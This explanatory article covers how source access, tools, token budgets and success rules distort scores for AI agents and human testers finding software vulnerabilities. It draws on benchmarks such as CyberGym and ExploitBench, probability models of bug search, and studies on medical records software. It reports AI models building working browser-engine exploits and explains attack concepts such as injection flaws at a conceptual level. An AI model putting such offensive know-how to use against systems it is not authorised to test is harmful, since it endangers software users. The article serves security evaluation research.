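# How source access, tools and budgets distort comparisons of AI vulnerability finding

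## What an information condition is and why scores depend on it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can misuse, for example to read private data, crash a service or run commands on someone else's machine. Vendors fix these flaws with patches, which are changes to the code. For decades people have looked for vulnerabilities by reading code, probing running systems and using fuzzers, programs that feed a target huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Since about 2024, systems based on large language models have done this work too, and companies, universities and government institutes publish scores for how well they do it.

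Those scores are hard to compare. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 50,000 sources on the subject for *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey) and found the claims scattered and rarely comparable. Some reports describe flagging suspicious code, while others describe delivering a fix that maintainers accepted. The amount of human help also varies.

Scores also depend heavily on what the tester had at the start. A system with the source code, a description of the bug and a day to work faces a different task from one with a web address and ten minutes. The *information condition* is everything a tester receives about the target and the bug: source code, compiled programs, documents, login credentials, hints, and feedback during the test. The *test conditions* are the information condition together with the tools, the budget, the number of attempts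 and the rule for success.

### From flaw to exploit

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about. It becomes a one-day once someone has disclosed or patched it, and it stays dangerous until users install the patch. Testers in a zero-day setting must find an unknown bug, while those in a one-day setting learn about a known bug in advance.

A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or script that triggers the bug, showing that it is real. An exploit turns the bug into a gain for the attacker. An image file that crashes a photo viewer is a PoC, while an image file that makes the viewer install the attacker's program is an exploit. A PoC can fall far short of an exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a PoC shows only that someone can reach the bug, not that an attacker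 could do harm with it.

A tester may be given the target as source code, a binary or a running service. Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions that has lost most of the names and comments, so the tester must work backwards from the instructions to understand it. Someone testing a running service sees even less, only the replies to the requests they send. The form matters for AI agents as it does for people. *MobileCybench* (2026) ran agents on the same Android targets with and without source code and measured a difference in what they found.

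Security testers call these situations black-box, grey-box and white-box. Under definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a black-box tester has no knowledge of the target's internal structure, a grey-box tester has some, and a white-box tester has explicit and substantial knowledge. Grey-box testing is also called focused testing.

Practitioners tend to classify security tests by what the customer provides. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve professional security testers. In a black-box job, the customer supplies only the scope of the test. In a grey-box job, the customer often also supplies login credentials or a description of the system's architecture, and in a white-box job, full access to the system or even the source code. The testers overwhelmingly recommended moving towards white-box work because it saves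 time and money and may cover more of the target. Pure source-code reviews remain rare, however, because of their cost.

These two ways of classifying a test can give different results. A customer who supplies no information about a popular open-source program has ordered a black-box test, but the tester can download the source code, and a language model may have read it in training. The labels are also coarse, since "grey-box" covers both a tester given a single password and one given a complete design document.

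### One website, three conditions

Suppose a dental clinic's booking site shows each invoice at a web address that ends in a number. The server checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to that visitor, so any patient can read another patient's invoice by changing the number.

A tester with only the site's URL has to map the public pages, guess which technologies the site uses and find some way to get an account. If the clinic gives accounts only to patients who register at the front desk, the tester may never see an invoice page. A failure here is weak evidence about the tester's ability to recognise the flaw.

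A tester who is given a login doesn't have to find a way in, and can see the number in the address and try the next one. The tester must still work out whose data came back and whether the site's rules allow that access. Happe and Cito describe testers who expect a refusal, get data instead, and cannot clearly tell whose it is. Testers therefore ask for one or more accounts in every user group and for documents on who may see what. Without those documents, they approximate the access rules by probing. According to the interviewees, tests of access rules take up most of the time and effort in web work, so a second login or a page of documentation can help a great deal.

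A tester who also has the source code can skip most of the guessing. The tester can list every page, open the function that serves invoices and see that it never compares the invoice's owner with the visitor. The tester must still notice that missing line among thousands and confirm the flaw on the live site. Reading the code can also use many tokens, the fragments of words in which language models read and write. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, built two test programs of roughly 10,500 and 12,900 lines and passed the whole code to an AI agent. The code alone took up about 113,000 and 153,000 tokens.

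### How testers run an AI agent

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a website, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop so it can keep acting. The model and scaffold together make an agent. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools, makes decisions in sequence and determines for itself how to accomplish a task. (NAAIMES is an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI.) Testers usually run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps it from affecting anything outside.

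David and Gervais's main experiment varied only whether the agent could see the source code. They wrote 20 small services, each with one main vulnerability, and put the agent and its target in separate containers, which are isolated packages of software that a tester can reset after each run. Each run was limited to 1,800 seconds, and each tool command to 300. The agent could reach the live service in every run, and in white-box runs it also received a read-only copy of the source code. Prompts, tools, reporting format and budget stayed the same throughout, so a difference between the two sets of runs is easy to interpret.

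An ordinary program, not a language model, then decided whether the attempt had worked. The score depends on what counts as success. Across all 600 runs, agents named the right class of vulnerability in 58.0% but backed it with a working demonstration in only 49.8%, and either figure could be reported as the detection rate.

Testers also choose a budget, which limits the number of steps, the running time, the money or the tokens. A token budget caps the text a model may read and write in one attempt. Such caps keep tests affordable and comparable, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that they rest on the assumption that more budget would hardly change the result. That assumption appears to be failing for recent models in cybersecurity.

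### Finding, reproducing and exploiting

Headlines about AI and hacking often merge three tasks. Lbath and colleagues use "discover" only when a system reports a real weakness without being pointed to a candidate. Reproducing a bug means starting from a known one and producing a proof of concept (PoC). Exploiting it means going on to build a working attack.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed example of a reproduction benchmark. It contains 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent tries an input against the vulnerable program, checks whether it crashes, and refines the input. The programs contain sanitizers, which are built-in checks that force a crash when, for example, the program accesses memory it should not. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the version before the patch but not the version after it.

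CyberGym comes in four levels, which differ only in the information condition:

| Level | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The source code before the patch |
| 1 | The same, plus a text description of the bug |
| 2 | The same as level 1, plus the crash report from a working PoC |
| 3 | The same as level 2, plus the patch and the patched code |

Level 1 is the main task. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) also chooses it as the most realistic of the four levels, because levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. In 2025 the best agents scored about 20% on level 1. The description they received already included the type of bug, its cause and its approximate location, so it would be wrong to report this result as "AI finds a fifth of vulnerabilities".

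The success check also rejects some real discoveries. An input that crashes both the unpatched and patched versions counts as a failure, even though it may have triggered a different bug that the patch didn't fix. Wang and colleagues examined such inputs and found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities. A reproduction score can therefore overstate or understate an agent's ability to find bugs.

Models that are similarly good at reproducing vulnerabilities can differ in how well they exploit them. Cheng and colleagues tested models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Each model received a vulnerable build and the patch, so this was a one-day setting. Every model tested could trigger the bugs. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, was able to run code of its choice on 21 of the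 41, and no other model did so on any of them with the same scaffold. Anthropic had earlier described its model Opus 4.6 as far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, with a success rate near zero at developing exploits on its own. Because Mythos Preview was given the patches, its 21 exploits don't show that it could have found the bugs without them.

In ExploitGym, a larger benchmark in the same report, the agent receives still more information, including source code, a description, a working PoC and the compiled program. It must break in and retrieve a flag, a secret string it should not otherwise be able to read. Mythos Preview retrieved the flag through the intended vulnerability on 157 of 898 tasks, or on 226 when any route counted.

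### Three comparisons people draw from scores

A tester who compares models to learn what each contributes should hold the tasks, information condition, tools, budget, number of attempts and success check equal. Whether to hold the scaffold equal is harder to decide, because a scaffold that suits one model may hamper another. NAAIMES advises that scoring must always be the same, but that how strictly evaluators fix prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. If they want to see each model's best performance, some tailoring is legitimate. Evaluators call the effort to bring out that performance elicitation. ExploitBench ran all models on the same scaffold with 300 turns, whereas ExploitGym gave them identical prompts and two hours but used the scaffold each developer recommends. Both choices are defensible, but they measure slightly different things.

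Even an attempt to match conditions can leave differences between two evaluations. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a re-implementation of the benchmark, set its message limit to correspond to the original's 100 steps and scored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 11.6% on level 1. Wang and colleagues had reported 9.4%. The new version had no internet access, among other differences, and nobody has shown which of them explains the higher score. Two models whose scores differ by 2 points in different publications may therefore be equally capable.

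Comparing AI with people requires the same information, access, working time and scoring for both sides. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) took more care over this than most in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professionals and several agents test a university network of about 8,000 machines. All worked from the same kind of virtual machine, and most agents received the same instructions. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall. It ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted, because the professionals had agreed to work for at least 10.

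The conditions were still not equal. The person who placed first had done a significant amount of reconnaissance before receiving the machine. ARTEMIS had up to eight sub-agents working at once, so an hour of its time was not equivalent to an hour of one person's. Researchers running this kind of study have to decide whether "equal time" means hours on the clock, hours of labour or money spent, and the choice can favour either side.

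Comparing this year's results with last year's requires keeping the old conditions, even those that now seem too restrictive. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* keeps the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task to make results comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. It also reports the conditions alongside the result. With that budget and set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection.

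To compare scores across years, testers also have to keep the success check fixed or rerun the old models. In April 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals fixed a fault that had made their version of CyberGym test the wrong PoC, and they declared all earlier results invalid. A chart combining scores from before and after the fix would confuse its effect with changes in the models' ability.

### Shifts and interactions

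Unequal conditions can distort a comparison in two ways. Write the score of model *m* under condition *c* as

S(m, c) = A(m) + C(c) + I(m, c)

where A is the model's general ability, C is the amount by which the condition raises or lowers every score alike, and I is whatever extra the condition does for that model in particular. C is a *shift* and I is an *interaction*.

Suppose model X scores 40% and model Y scores 30% without source code, and access to source code adds 25 points to each score. When both are tested with source code, they score 65% and 55%, and the gap is still 10 points because both scores rose by the same amount. But if one laboratory tests X without source code and another tests Y with it, the published scores are 40% and 55%, and the weaker model appears to be 15 points better.

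Now suppose that source code adds 10 points to X's score and 30 to Y's. Y leads by 60% to 50% when both models have the source, but X leads by 40% to 30% when neither does. Both tests are correct and treat the models equally, yet they rank the models in opposite orders. Giving both models the same access does not remove this interaction between model and access, and the only way to detect it is to test both models under both conditions. A ceiling on scores can also cause an interaction, because a model that already scores 90% has little room to gain from help that lifts a weaker one by 30 points.

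David and Gervais's results may show that source access changes how much running extra agents helps. They compared a single agent with three independent copies, counting only the best result of the three. The three copies led by 20.0 percentage points without source code and by only 6.7 with it, so a buyer who saw only the black-box runs would have more reason to pay for three agents than one who saw only the white-box runs. With just 20 targets, the uncertainty is wide (8.3 to 33.3 points without source, 0 to 15.0 with it). Because these ranges overlap, it is likely but not established that source access changes the size of the lead.

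According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so giving every model the same low token cap hides part of the newer models' lead.

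## What theory predicts about access, effort and bugs found

The gap between two testers can change with the information condition even when access helps both of them equally. A simple model of search shows why. Suppose a program contains one bug and a tester keeps trying inputs or ideas, each with the same small chance of hitting it. The chance that the tester has found the bug by the end of the test is then

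P = 1 − exp(−r·a·t)

Here r is the tester's rate, the average number of times per hour that this tester would hit the bug under some reference condition. The access multiplier a equals 1 under that condition, rises if source code or a hint makes the bug easier to find, and falls if the tester has less information. The time t is the length of the test in hours, although it could also be measured in tokens or attempts.

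The formula comes from the probability that every try fails. If each try succeeds with probability p, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which is very close to exp(−np) for small p. Here np is the same quantity as r·a·t. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, start from the same calculation for fuzzers that draw inputs at random. The model assumes that tries are independent, that the tester neither learns nor tires, and that access multiplies every tester's rate by the same factor.

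Take two testers with one hour each, where B works twice as fast as A:

| Access multiplier a | Tester A (r = 1) | Tester B (r = 2) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 63.2% | 86.5% | 23.3 points |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.995% | 0.7 points |

The same twofold difference in speed produces a gap of about 5 points, 23 points or less than 1 point. The largest gap it can produce is 25 points, when A scores 50% and B scores 75%.

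Suppose one laboratory tests A with a = 0.05 and another tests B with a = 1. The published scores are 4.9% and 86.5%, a rise of 82 points that comes mostly from access. Giving A the better access would lift its score by 58 points, leaving 23 for B's greater speed. If we count speed first, it adds 5 points and access adds 77.

Taking logarithms removes the distortion, because −ln(1 − P) equals r·a·t. In every row of the table, this quantity is twice as large for B as for A. But a single score gives only the product of the three terms. A slow tester with the source code and a fast one without it can get identical scores, so estimating the access term a requires testing the same tester with and without the code.

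### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that everyone scores near zero, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that everyone scores near 100%. Both hide differences in ability, and small samples make this worse. With a = 0.05 and 20 bugs of equal difficulty, A would find nothing in 37% of tests and B in 14%. With a = 5 and 100 bugs, A would find all of them in about half of tests, and would then look as good as B.

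Böhme and Falk saw both effects in real fuzzers. They ran LibFuzzer, a widely used fuzzer from Google, 20 times for up to six hours on each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. They then estimated how the chance of finding each vulnerability within 20 seconds changed as computing power grew. The chance typically stayed near zero at first, then climbed and leveled off near one. On a single machine, LibFuzzer found the bug in c-ares, a networking library, within 20 seconds in all 20 runs, but it never found the bugs in HarfBuzz and Little CMS. Another fuzzer could not have scored higher than LibFuzzer on c-ares or lower on HarfBuzz, so a comparison using only one of these programs could have missed a difference between the two fuzzers.

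### The cost of the next bug

Most programs contain many bugs, some far harder to find than others. In data from almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time, Böhme and Falk found that each doubling of computing power added roughly the same number of new finds, or fewer. The computing power needed to find each further bug therefore grows exponentially. They imagine Google finding nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then finding five critical bugs in a month on 2.5 million. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need at least 250 million machines to find five more in a month.

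Finding the same bugs again is much easier, since twice as many machines need half the time. This second result follows from how Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines. They divided the recorded times by the number of machines, which assumes that machines share their progress instantly and without overhead. When they ran up to 32 fuzzers in parallel without sharing, coverage grew much more slowly.

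They explain the exponential cost by adding up the discovery curves for single bugs. In a simulation with 1,000 bugs, they spread the chances of discovery evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that about as many bugs had a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Each doubling of effort then moves another batch of bugs from almost never found to almost always found. The rule fails if only one bug remains or if all bugs are equally hard to find. Real programs can also depart from it. In libxml2, a library that reads XML files, progress suddenly sped up after a long quiet stretch.

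How evenly a benchmark's bugs are spread in difficulty therefore affects what unequal access does to a comparison. If they are spread as in the simulation, the number found grows with

log(r·a·t) = log r + log a + log t

and access becomes a pure shift: a tester who is twice as fast finds the same number of extra bugs at every level of access. If the bugs are all about equally hard, the gap swells and shrinks as in the table. An even spread doesn't rescue a mismatched comparison, though. Moving from a = 0.05 to a = 1 is worth as much as doubling the tester's speed 4.3 times, so access would still account for about four-fifths of the rise from A to B. AI agents show a similar pattern with tokens, where scores have tended to rise with the logarithm of the budget.

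Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers by the time they take to find the same bugs. Counting the bugs found in a fixed time can make a large advantage look small, because a fuzzer that finds only a few more bugs may be many times faster.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Security researchers have long disputed whether publishing source code helps defenders fix bugs more than it helps attackers exploit them. In 2002 Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under a standard model of how software becomes more reliable, publishing the code helps both sides equally, so the effects cancel out.

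The argument rests on a result from Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*. Suppose testing triggers bug i at a rate of q_i times per hour, so that the bug survives t hours of testing with probability exp(−q_i·t). Testers soon hit the common bugs, developers fix them, and the rare ones remain. The rate at which the remaining bugs cause failures is approximately

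Σ q_i·exp(−q_i·t) ≈ K/t

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. As a rule of thumb, software that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000 hours of testing. The approximation corresponds to the same even spread of bugs over a logarithmic scale that Böhme and Falk used. It also leads to their result: if testers find bugs at a rate of K/t, the total grows with the logarithm of t.

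Suppose that withholding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If the defenders tested for t hours with the source, an attacker without it finds bugs at a rate of only K/(λt). If the defenders also lacked the source, their t hours were worth only t/λ hours of testing with it. The extra bugs they missed exactly offset the attacker's handicap, so the rate is K/t, the same as when both sides have the source.

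The same formula gives a bug-finding rate of λK/t for a newcomer who has the source when the defenders tested without it. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson's 2005 restatement, cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. An AI system that reads the source of a program that people had mostly tested from outside could therefore find bugs several times faster than they recently had, even if it is no better at finding bugs than they are.

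As Anderson sets out, the symmetry holds only if there are enough bugs for statistics to work, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, testers discover them at random, and developers fix them at once. Any of these conditions can fail. IBM, for instance, used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported them. Bugs can also be related, so that one discovery leads to many others. The processors that protect cash-machine PINs had been in use for about 20 years and attracted little outside attention, but after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more soon followed.

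Attackers have the advantage when a system has many bugs that are each very hard to find. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each taking a billion hours to find on average. Because there are so many, an attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only 0.1%.

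Records of disclosed vulnerabilities give the reliability models mixed support. Anderson cites work by Eric Rescorla showing that discovery uses up the stock of vulnerabilities very slowly, as the K/t formula implies. However, *Time Lag-Based Modelling for Software Vulnerability Exploitation Process* reports that the linear and exponential trends Rescorla estimated fit the data for Red Hat 7.0 but not for Windows NT 4, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD. Such records are a weak test of theories about effort because they measure calendar time, not the hours people spent looking.

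### When cheap random testing wins

So far we have assumed that using the source code takes no time. In practice, analysing a program takes time that the tester could have spent trying inputs. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes how white-box fuzzers analyse the program and solve equations to work through its interesting paths systematically. Each input they generate is better targeted than a random one but takes longer to produce.

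In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculate how much longer systematic testing can take per test before random testing becomes the better choice. They divide all possible inputs into classes in which either every input reveals the same error or none reveals any. An ideal systematic tester tries exactly one input from each class and takes c time units per test. A random tester takes one unit per test but often picks an input from a class it has already tried.

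Random testing therefore starts fast and slows down, while systematic testing advances steadily. With 100 classes of equal size and c = 2, after 80 time units the random tester has covered 55% of the inputs and the systematic one 40%. They draw level at 160 units, when both have covered 80%. For classes of any size, Böhme and Paul show that the systematic tester can reach a share x of the inputs sooner only if c stays below roughly

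1 / (e·x·(1 − x))

where e is about 2.718. The limit is 4.1 for 90% coverage and 37 for 99%. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one has to take less than 41 to win the race to 90%. These limits are generous to the systematic tester. In simulations with 1,000 classes, the break-even cost for 99% coverage never exceeded 7, and real tools lack the ideal tester's perfect knowledge of the classes.

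The result changes when the goal is to find errors in very small classes. In one simulation with a few huge classes and many tiny ones, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. A systematic tester could have taken 100 times as long on each test and still found as many in the same total time. Böhme and Paul give the example of code that runs only if a variable equals 780234. Randomly chosen 32-bit numbers would match it about once in 4.3 billion tries, while anyone reading the source can see the number.

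AI agents face the same trade-off in tokens. Suppose an agent with a budget of 200,000 tokens read the smaller of David and Gervais's large programs, which is 113,000 tokens long. Only 87,000 tokens would remain, and the source code would have to make the agent 2.3 times as productive per token to break even. Reading the same program would use less than 5% of AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens. A test with a small budget can therefore make source access look useless or even harmful.

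### Missing information and uneven help

For some bugs, such as the dental clinic's invoice flaw when the tester has no account, a is zero. Such bugs keep the maximum score well below 100%. Suppose 40% of the bugs on a benchmark require a login that no tester receives. Two testers who find 95% and 99.8% of the other bugs then score 57% and 60%. The second tester is twice as fast as the first and has almost no room left to improve, even though its score is only 60%.

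It is hard to tell from failed runs alone whether a bug is unreachable or just rarely found. After twenty failures, the chance of success per run could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone has to work out whether the bug can be reached with the information supplied, for example by checking that a known solution uses nothing else.

Access may also help some testers more than others. In the search model, this interaction means that each tester has a different a. For example, one tester might be twice as fast as another without source code. If source code quadruples the slower tester's rate but raises the faster tester's rate by only half, the slower tester moves ahead. Human testers differ in similar ways. Anderson notes that software can look very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, and then another person quickly finds a number of bugs,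 which suggests that a tester's rate varies from bug to bug.

A change in the testers' ranking is stronger evidence that access helps them unevenly than a change in the gap between them. If access multiplied every tester's rate of finding bugs by the same factor, the gap could grow or shrink, but the faster tester would stay ahead, apart from chance. The smaller lead that David and Gervais's three agents had with source code could therefore be partly a ceiling effect.

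## Experiments with human testers

Glenford Myers in 1978, and Victor Basili and Richard Selby in 1987, ran early experiments comparing three ways of finding ordinary software faults. In functional testing, the tester works from the specification. In structural testing, the tester uses the code to choose tests. In code reading, the tester reads the code without running the program. The best method depended on the testers' experience and on the program.

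Security researchers later made similar comparisons, but none of their experiments in this section changed source access alone. They usually also changed whether a person or a tool did the searching. For *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner searched nine implementations of the same web application. A person reviewed the source code, and an automated tool attacked the running program from outside. In studies of medical records software, people instead tested the running system while a tool read the source. If one method finds more bugs in either design, the cause could be access to the source or the difference between people and tools.

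### Four methods on medical records software

In 2011, Austin's *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* compared four methods on two open-source programs that US clinics used to store patient records. OpenEMR had about 278,000 lines of code and Tolven eCHR had about 467,000. Austin and Laurie Williams also published the comparison as a conference paper, *One Technique Is Not Enough*.

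In exploratory testing, people logged in, moved from page to page and chose attacks based on their experience. In systematic testing, they worked through a written plan of 137 tests. IBM's AppScan, an automated scanner, logged in, crawled the pages and sent attacks. Fortify 360, a static analysis tool, searched the source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Both tools raise false alarms, so a person had to check each report.

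| Method | OpenEMR: bugs | Hours | Bugs per hour | Tolven: bugs | Hours | Bugs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 12 | 30 | 0.40 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Systematic testing | 63 | 67 | 0.94 | 37 | 67 | 0.55 |
| Automated scanner | 710 | 10 | 71 | 22 | 1 | 22 |
| Static analysis | 1,321 | 40 | 33 | 50 | 18 | 2.8 |

On both programs, static analysis found the most bugs and the scanner found the most per hour. False alarms explain much of the difference in hourly rate. Of the 2,315 security reports that Fortify produced for Tolven, 98% were false, and sorting them took 18 hours. The scanner produced 37 reports on Tolven, 15 of them false.

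The hours in the table measure different things. For the two tools, they cover only the time people spent checking reports. The scanner also ran unattended for six and a half hours on OpenEMR and eight hours on Tolven. Including that time lowers its rate to 43 bugs per hour on OpenEMR and 2.4 on Tolven. The Tolven figure is slightly below the rate for static analysis, which still excludes that tool's running time.

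Developing the method and writing the test plan took 60 of the 67 hours recorded for systematic testing, and the table counts all 60 toward each program. Running the plan took six to eight hours per program. A team that already had the plan would have found about nine bugs per hour on OpenEMR and five on Tolven, roughly ten times the rates in the table.

The exploratory testers also spent unequal time on the two programs, partly because of what they found. Six people worked on OpenEMR, and they kept going longer because finding one bug often leads to others. The testers stopped working on Tolven after 15 hours, having found no bugs. Tolven did contain bugs that an outsider could find. Two students who combined manual testing with several tools found some that all four methods had missed, including an attack that worked in five input fields.

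Austin, Holmgreen and Williams added a third program, PatientOS, in *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (2013). AppScan could not test it because it was not a web application. Static analysis again found the most bugs, 145. Systematic testing found 37, and 14 hours of exploratory testing found one.

### How much the methods overlap

Static analysis found 1,371 bugs across OpenEMR and Tolven. Austin checked which of these the other methods had also found. Exploratory testing had found five, the scanner five and systematic testing six, each less than half a percent of the total.

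That percentage exaggerates the difference between the methods. Exploratory testing found only 12 bugs, so it could not have covered even 1% of the 1,371. Static analysis found five of those 12 (42%), and systematic testing found all of them. Reports of overlap therefore need to state which method's bugs form the denominator.

The result also depends on when two reports count as the same bug. Most of the bugs that static analysis found in the two programs were SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a database query. Static analysis found 989 of these flaws and the scanner found 214, and Austin judged that none of them matched. But OpenEMR sent all its database queries through one custom function that did too little to check its input. Static analysis reported each line that called the function unsafely, while a scanner reports the page and the input that caused trouble.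 If developers could have repaired that one function, they might have removed hundreds of entries from both lists, and the two methods may have found the same weakness.

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on a larger program, OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They used a stricter rule for counting bugs, treating two reports as separate only if developers could fix them independently. When they were unsure, they assumed that developers could.

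The testers were five researchers and 63 students from a graduate security course. For exploratory testing, 62 of the students each searched for three hours and recorded the session on video. Students and researchers wrote 131 systematic tests, and two people ran each one. The researchers also ran two scanners and two static analysis tools and checked the output. The bug counts below combine all this work, but the hourly rates come only from student teams.

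| Method | Distinct bugs | More severe bugs | Found by no other method | Bugs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Static analysis shared only one bug with any other method, a server error page that revealed information about the system. The three methods that tested the running program overlapped much more, since other methods also found 26 of the 37 bugs from systematic testing and 10 of the 23 from the scanners. The low overlap that these studies report is therefore mainly between tools that read code and methods that test a running system.

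Some of this gap probably comes from access to the source. One static tool found 56 places where the program might leave a database connection or similar resource open. Someone clicking through the site would rarely notice such a fault. But exploratory and systematic testers found 12 failures in security logging, while static analysis found none. A logging failure is often a record that the program should have written but didn't, so there may be no suspicious line for a tool to match.

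### Different methods, different kinds of bugs

Exploratory testing found 119 of the 150 injection flaws in OpenMRS that were more severe. Injection flaws include cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that later runs in another user's browser. Systematic testing did best on login and password problems. In the earlier studies, systematic testing found the most design flaws, such as missing audit records, and static analysis found the most coding errors.

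The types of bugs a method finds depend partly on what its users decided to look for. In the earlier test plan, 58 of the 137 tests concerned logging and auditing, and systematic testing found 136 bugs across the three programs, 99 of them logging failures. Elder and colleagues based their plan on a newer industry standard, and only five of their 131 tests concerned logging. Three of the 37 bugs they found were logging failures. Both groups used systematic testing, so the difference probably comes more from the plans and the programs than from the method.

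Severity also depends on human decisions. In the table, exploratory testing found 165 severe bugs and static analysis found 142. But the static tools had rated another 233 bugs as highly severe, all related to forged requests, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a command. Elder and colleagues moved these to the less severe group because each one posed little risk by itself. One of the scanners had reported the program's lack of protection against forged requests as a single bug of low severity. The downgrade seems reasonable, but without it static analysis would have led by 375 to 165.

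### Total yield and yield per hour

Static analysis found the most bugs in all four medical records programs. In a smaller experiment by Scandariato, Walden and Joosen, *Static analysis versus penetration testing* (2013), nine participants examined two open-source blogging applications. They found more vulnerabilities with static analysis than with black-box penetration testing, and in less time.

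The studies disagree about which method is fastest. Austin found that the scanner produced the most bugs per hour. *An Empirical Case Study to Compare the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Metro, 2020), a thesis on vulnerability detection techniques from the same university, found the same. In the experiment with blogging applications, static analysis was faster than penetration testing. On OpenMRS, exploratory testing was fastest and the scanners were slowest.

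Some of this disagreement may come from how bugs were counted. On OpenMRS, the scanners raised 787 genuine alarms, but these came from only 23 distinct bugs, about 34 alarms per bug. For static analysis the ratio was close to one. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies counted each genuine alarm as a bug, but they could not confirm this because those studies give no counting rules. If the 710 scanner results for OpenEMR shrank by the same factor, about 21 bugs would remain, and the scanner's rate would drop from 71 per hour to about two, far behind static analysis. This only illustrates how much the counting rule could matter, since the ratio for AppScan on OpenEMR may have been quite different.

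The results also depended on who used the tools. Student teams using static analysis on OpenMRS found 1.17 bugs per hour, while the researchers found an estimated 18 to 32 per hour using static analysis on the same program. The students had examined a sample of reports from part of the program, and one of their two tools was different, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure skill alone. Still, exploratory testing ranked first in bugs found per hour only because the comparison used the students' rates. At the researchers' rate, static analysis would have been at least eight times as fast as the students' exploratory testing.

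A rate measured on small teams can also mislead anyone planning a large effort. The 62 students spent 186 hours on exploratory testing and together found 185 distinct bugs, or about one per hour. Separate teams averaged 2.22 per hour. The combined rate is lower partly because many students reported the same bugs and partly because the researchers discarded reports they could not reproduce. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing data showed similar diminishing returns.

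Total yield has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for how much work went into each method. The researchers spent more than 20 hours with each static tool, far less than the 186 hours of exploratory testing. Giving each method the same hours would make the totals easier to compare, but researchers would still have to decide whether to count a tool's running time. Lin and colleagues faced a similar problem with parallel sub-agents.

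The ranking could also change with the length of the test. Several student teams expected manual testing to slow down once they had tried their best ideas. One team pointed out that a scanner could keep running for years if time and memory allowed. A method that finds obvious bugs quickly has an advantage in a three-hour session, but in a month-long project it may fall behind one that starts slowly and keeps finding them.

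### Students, small samples and unequal training

The students on OpenMRS used static analysis and wrote their first systematic tests early in the course, then ran the scanners, and did exploratory testing at the end, when they knew both the program and the subject better. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (Elder, 2021) reports that several students thought this experience had contributed to their success with exploratory testing.

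The course therefore cannot separate the effect of exploratory testing from the effect of a semester's practice. Some of the improvement may be specific to exploratory testing, which relies more on the tester's judgement than running a scanner does. A fairer experiment would have half the students begin with that method and half finish with it. The researchers could then see how much of exploratory testing's lead remained.

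Most of the students were also new to security. The students' median experience in industry was one year, and those who had worked in industry typically said that little of the work involved security, so their results may not apply to professionals. A professional might recognise more flaws during exploratory testing but might sort a static tool's output much faster, so it is unclear which method would gain more from experience.

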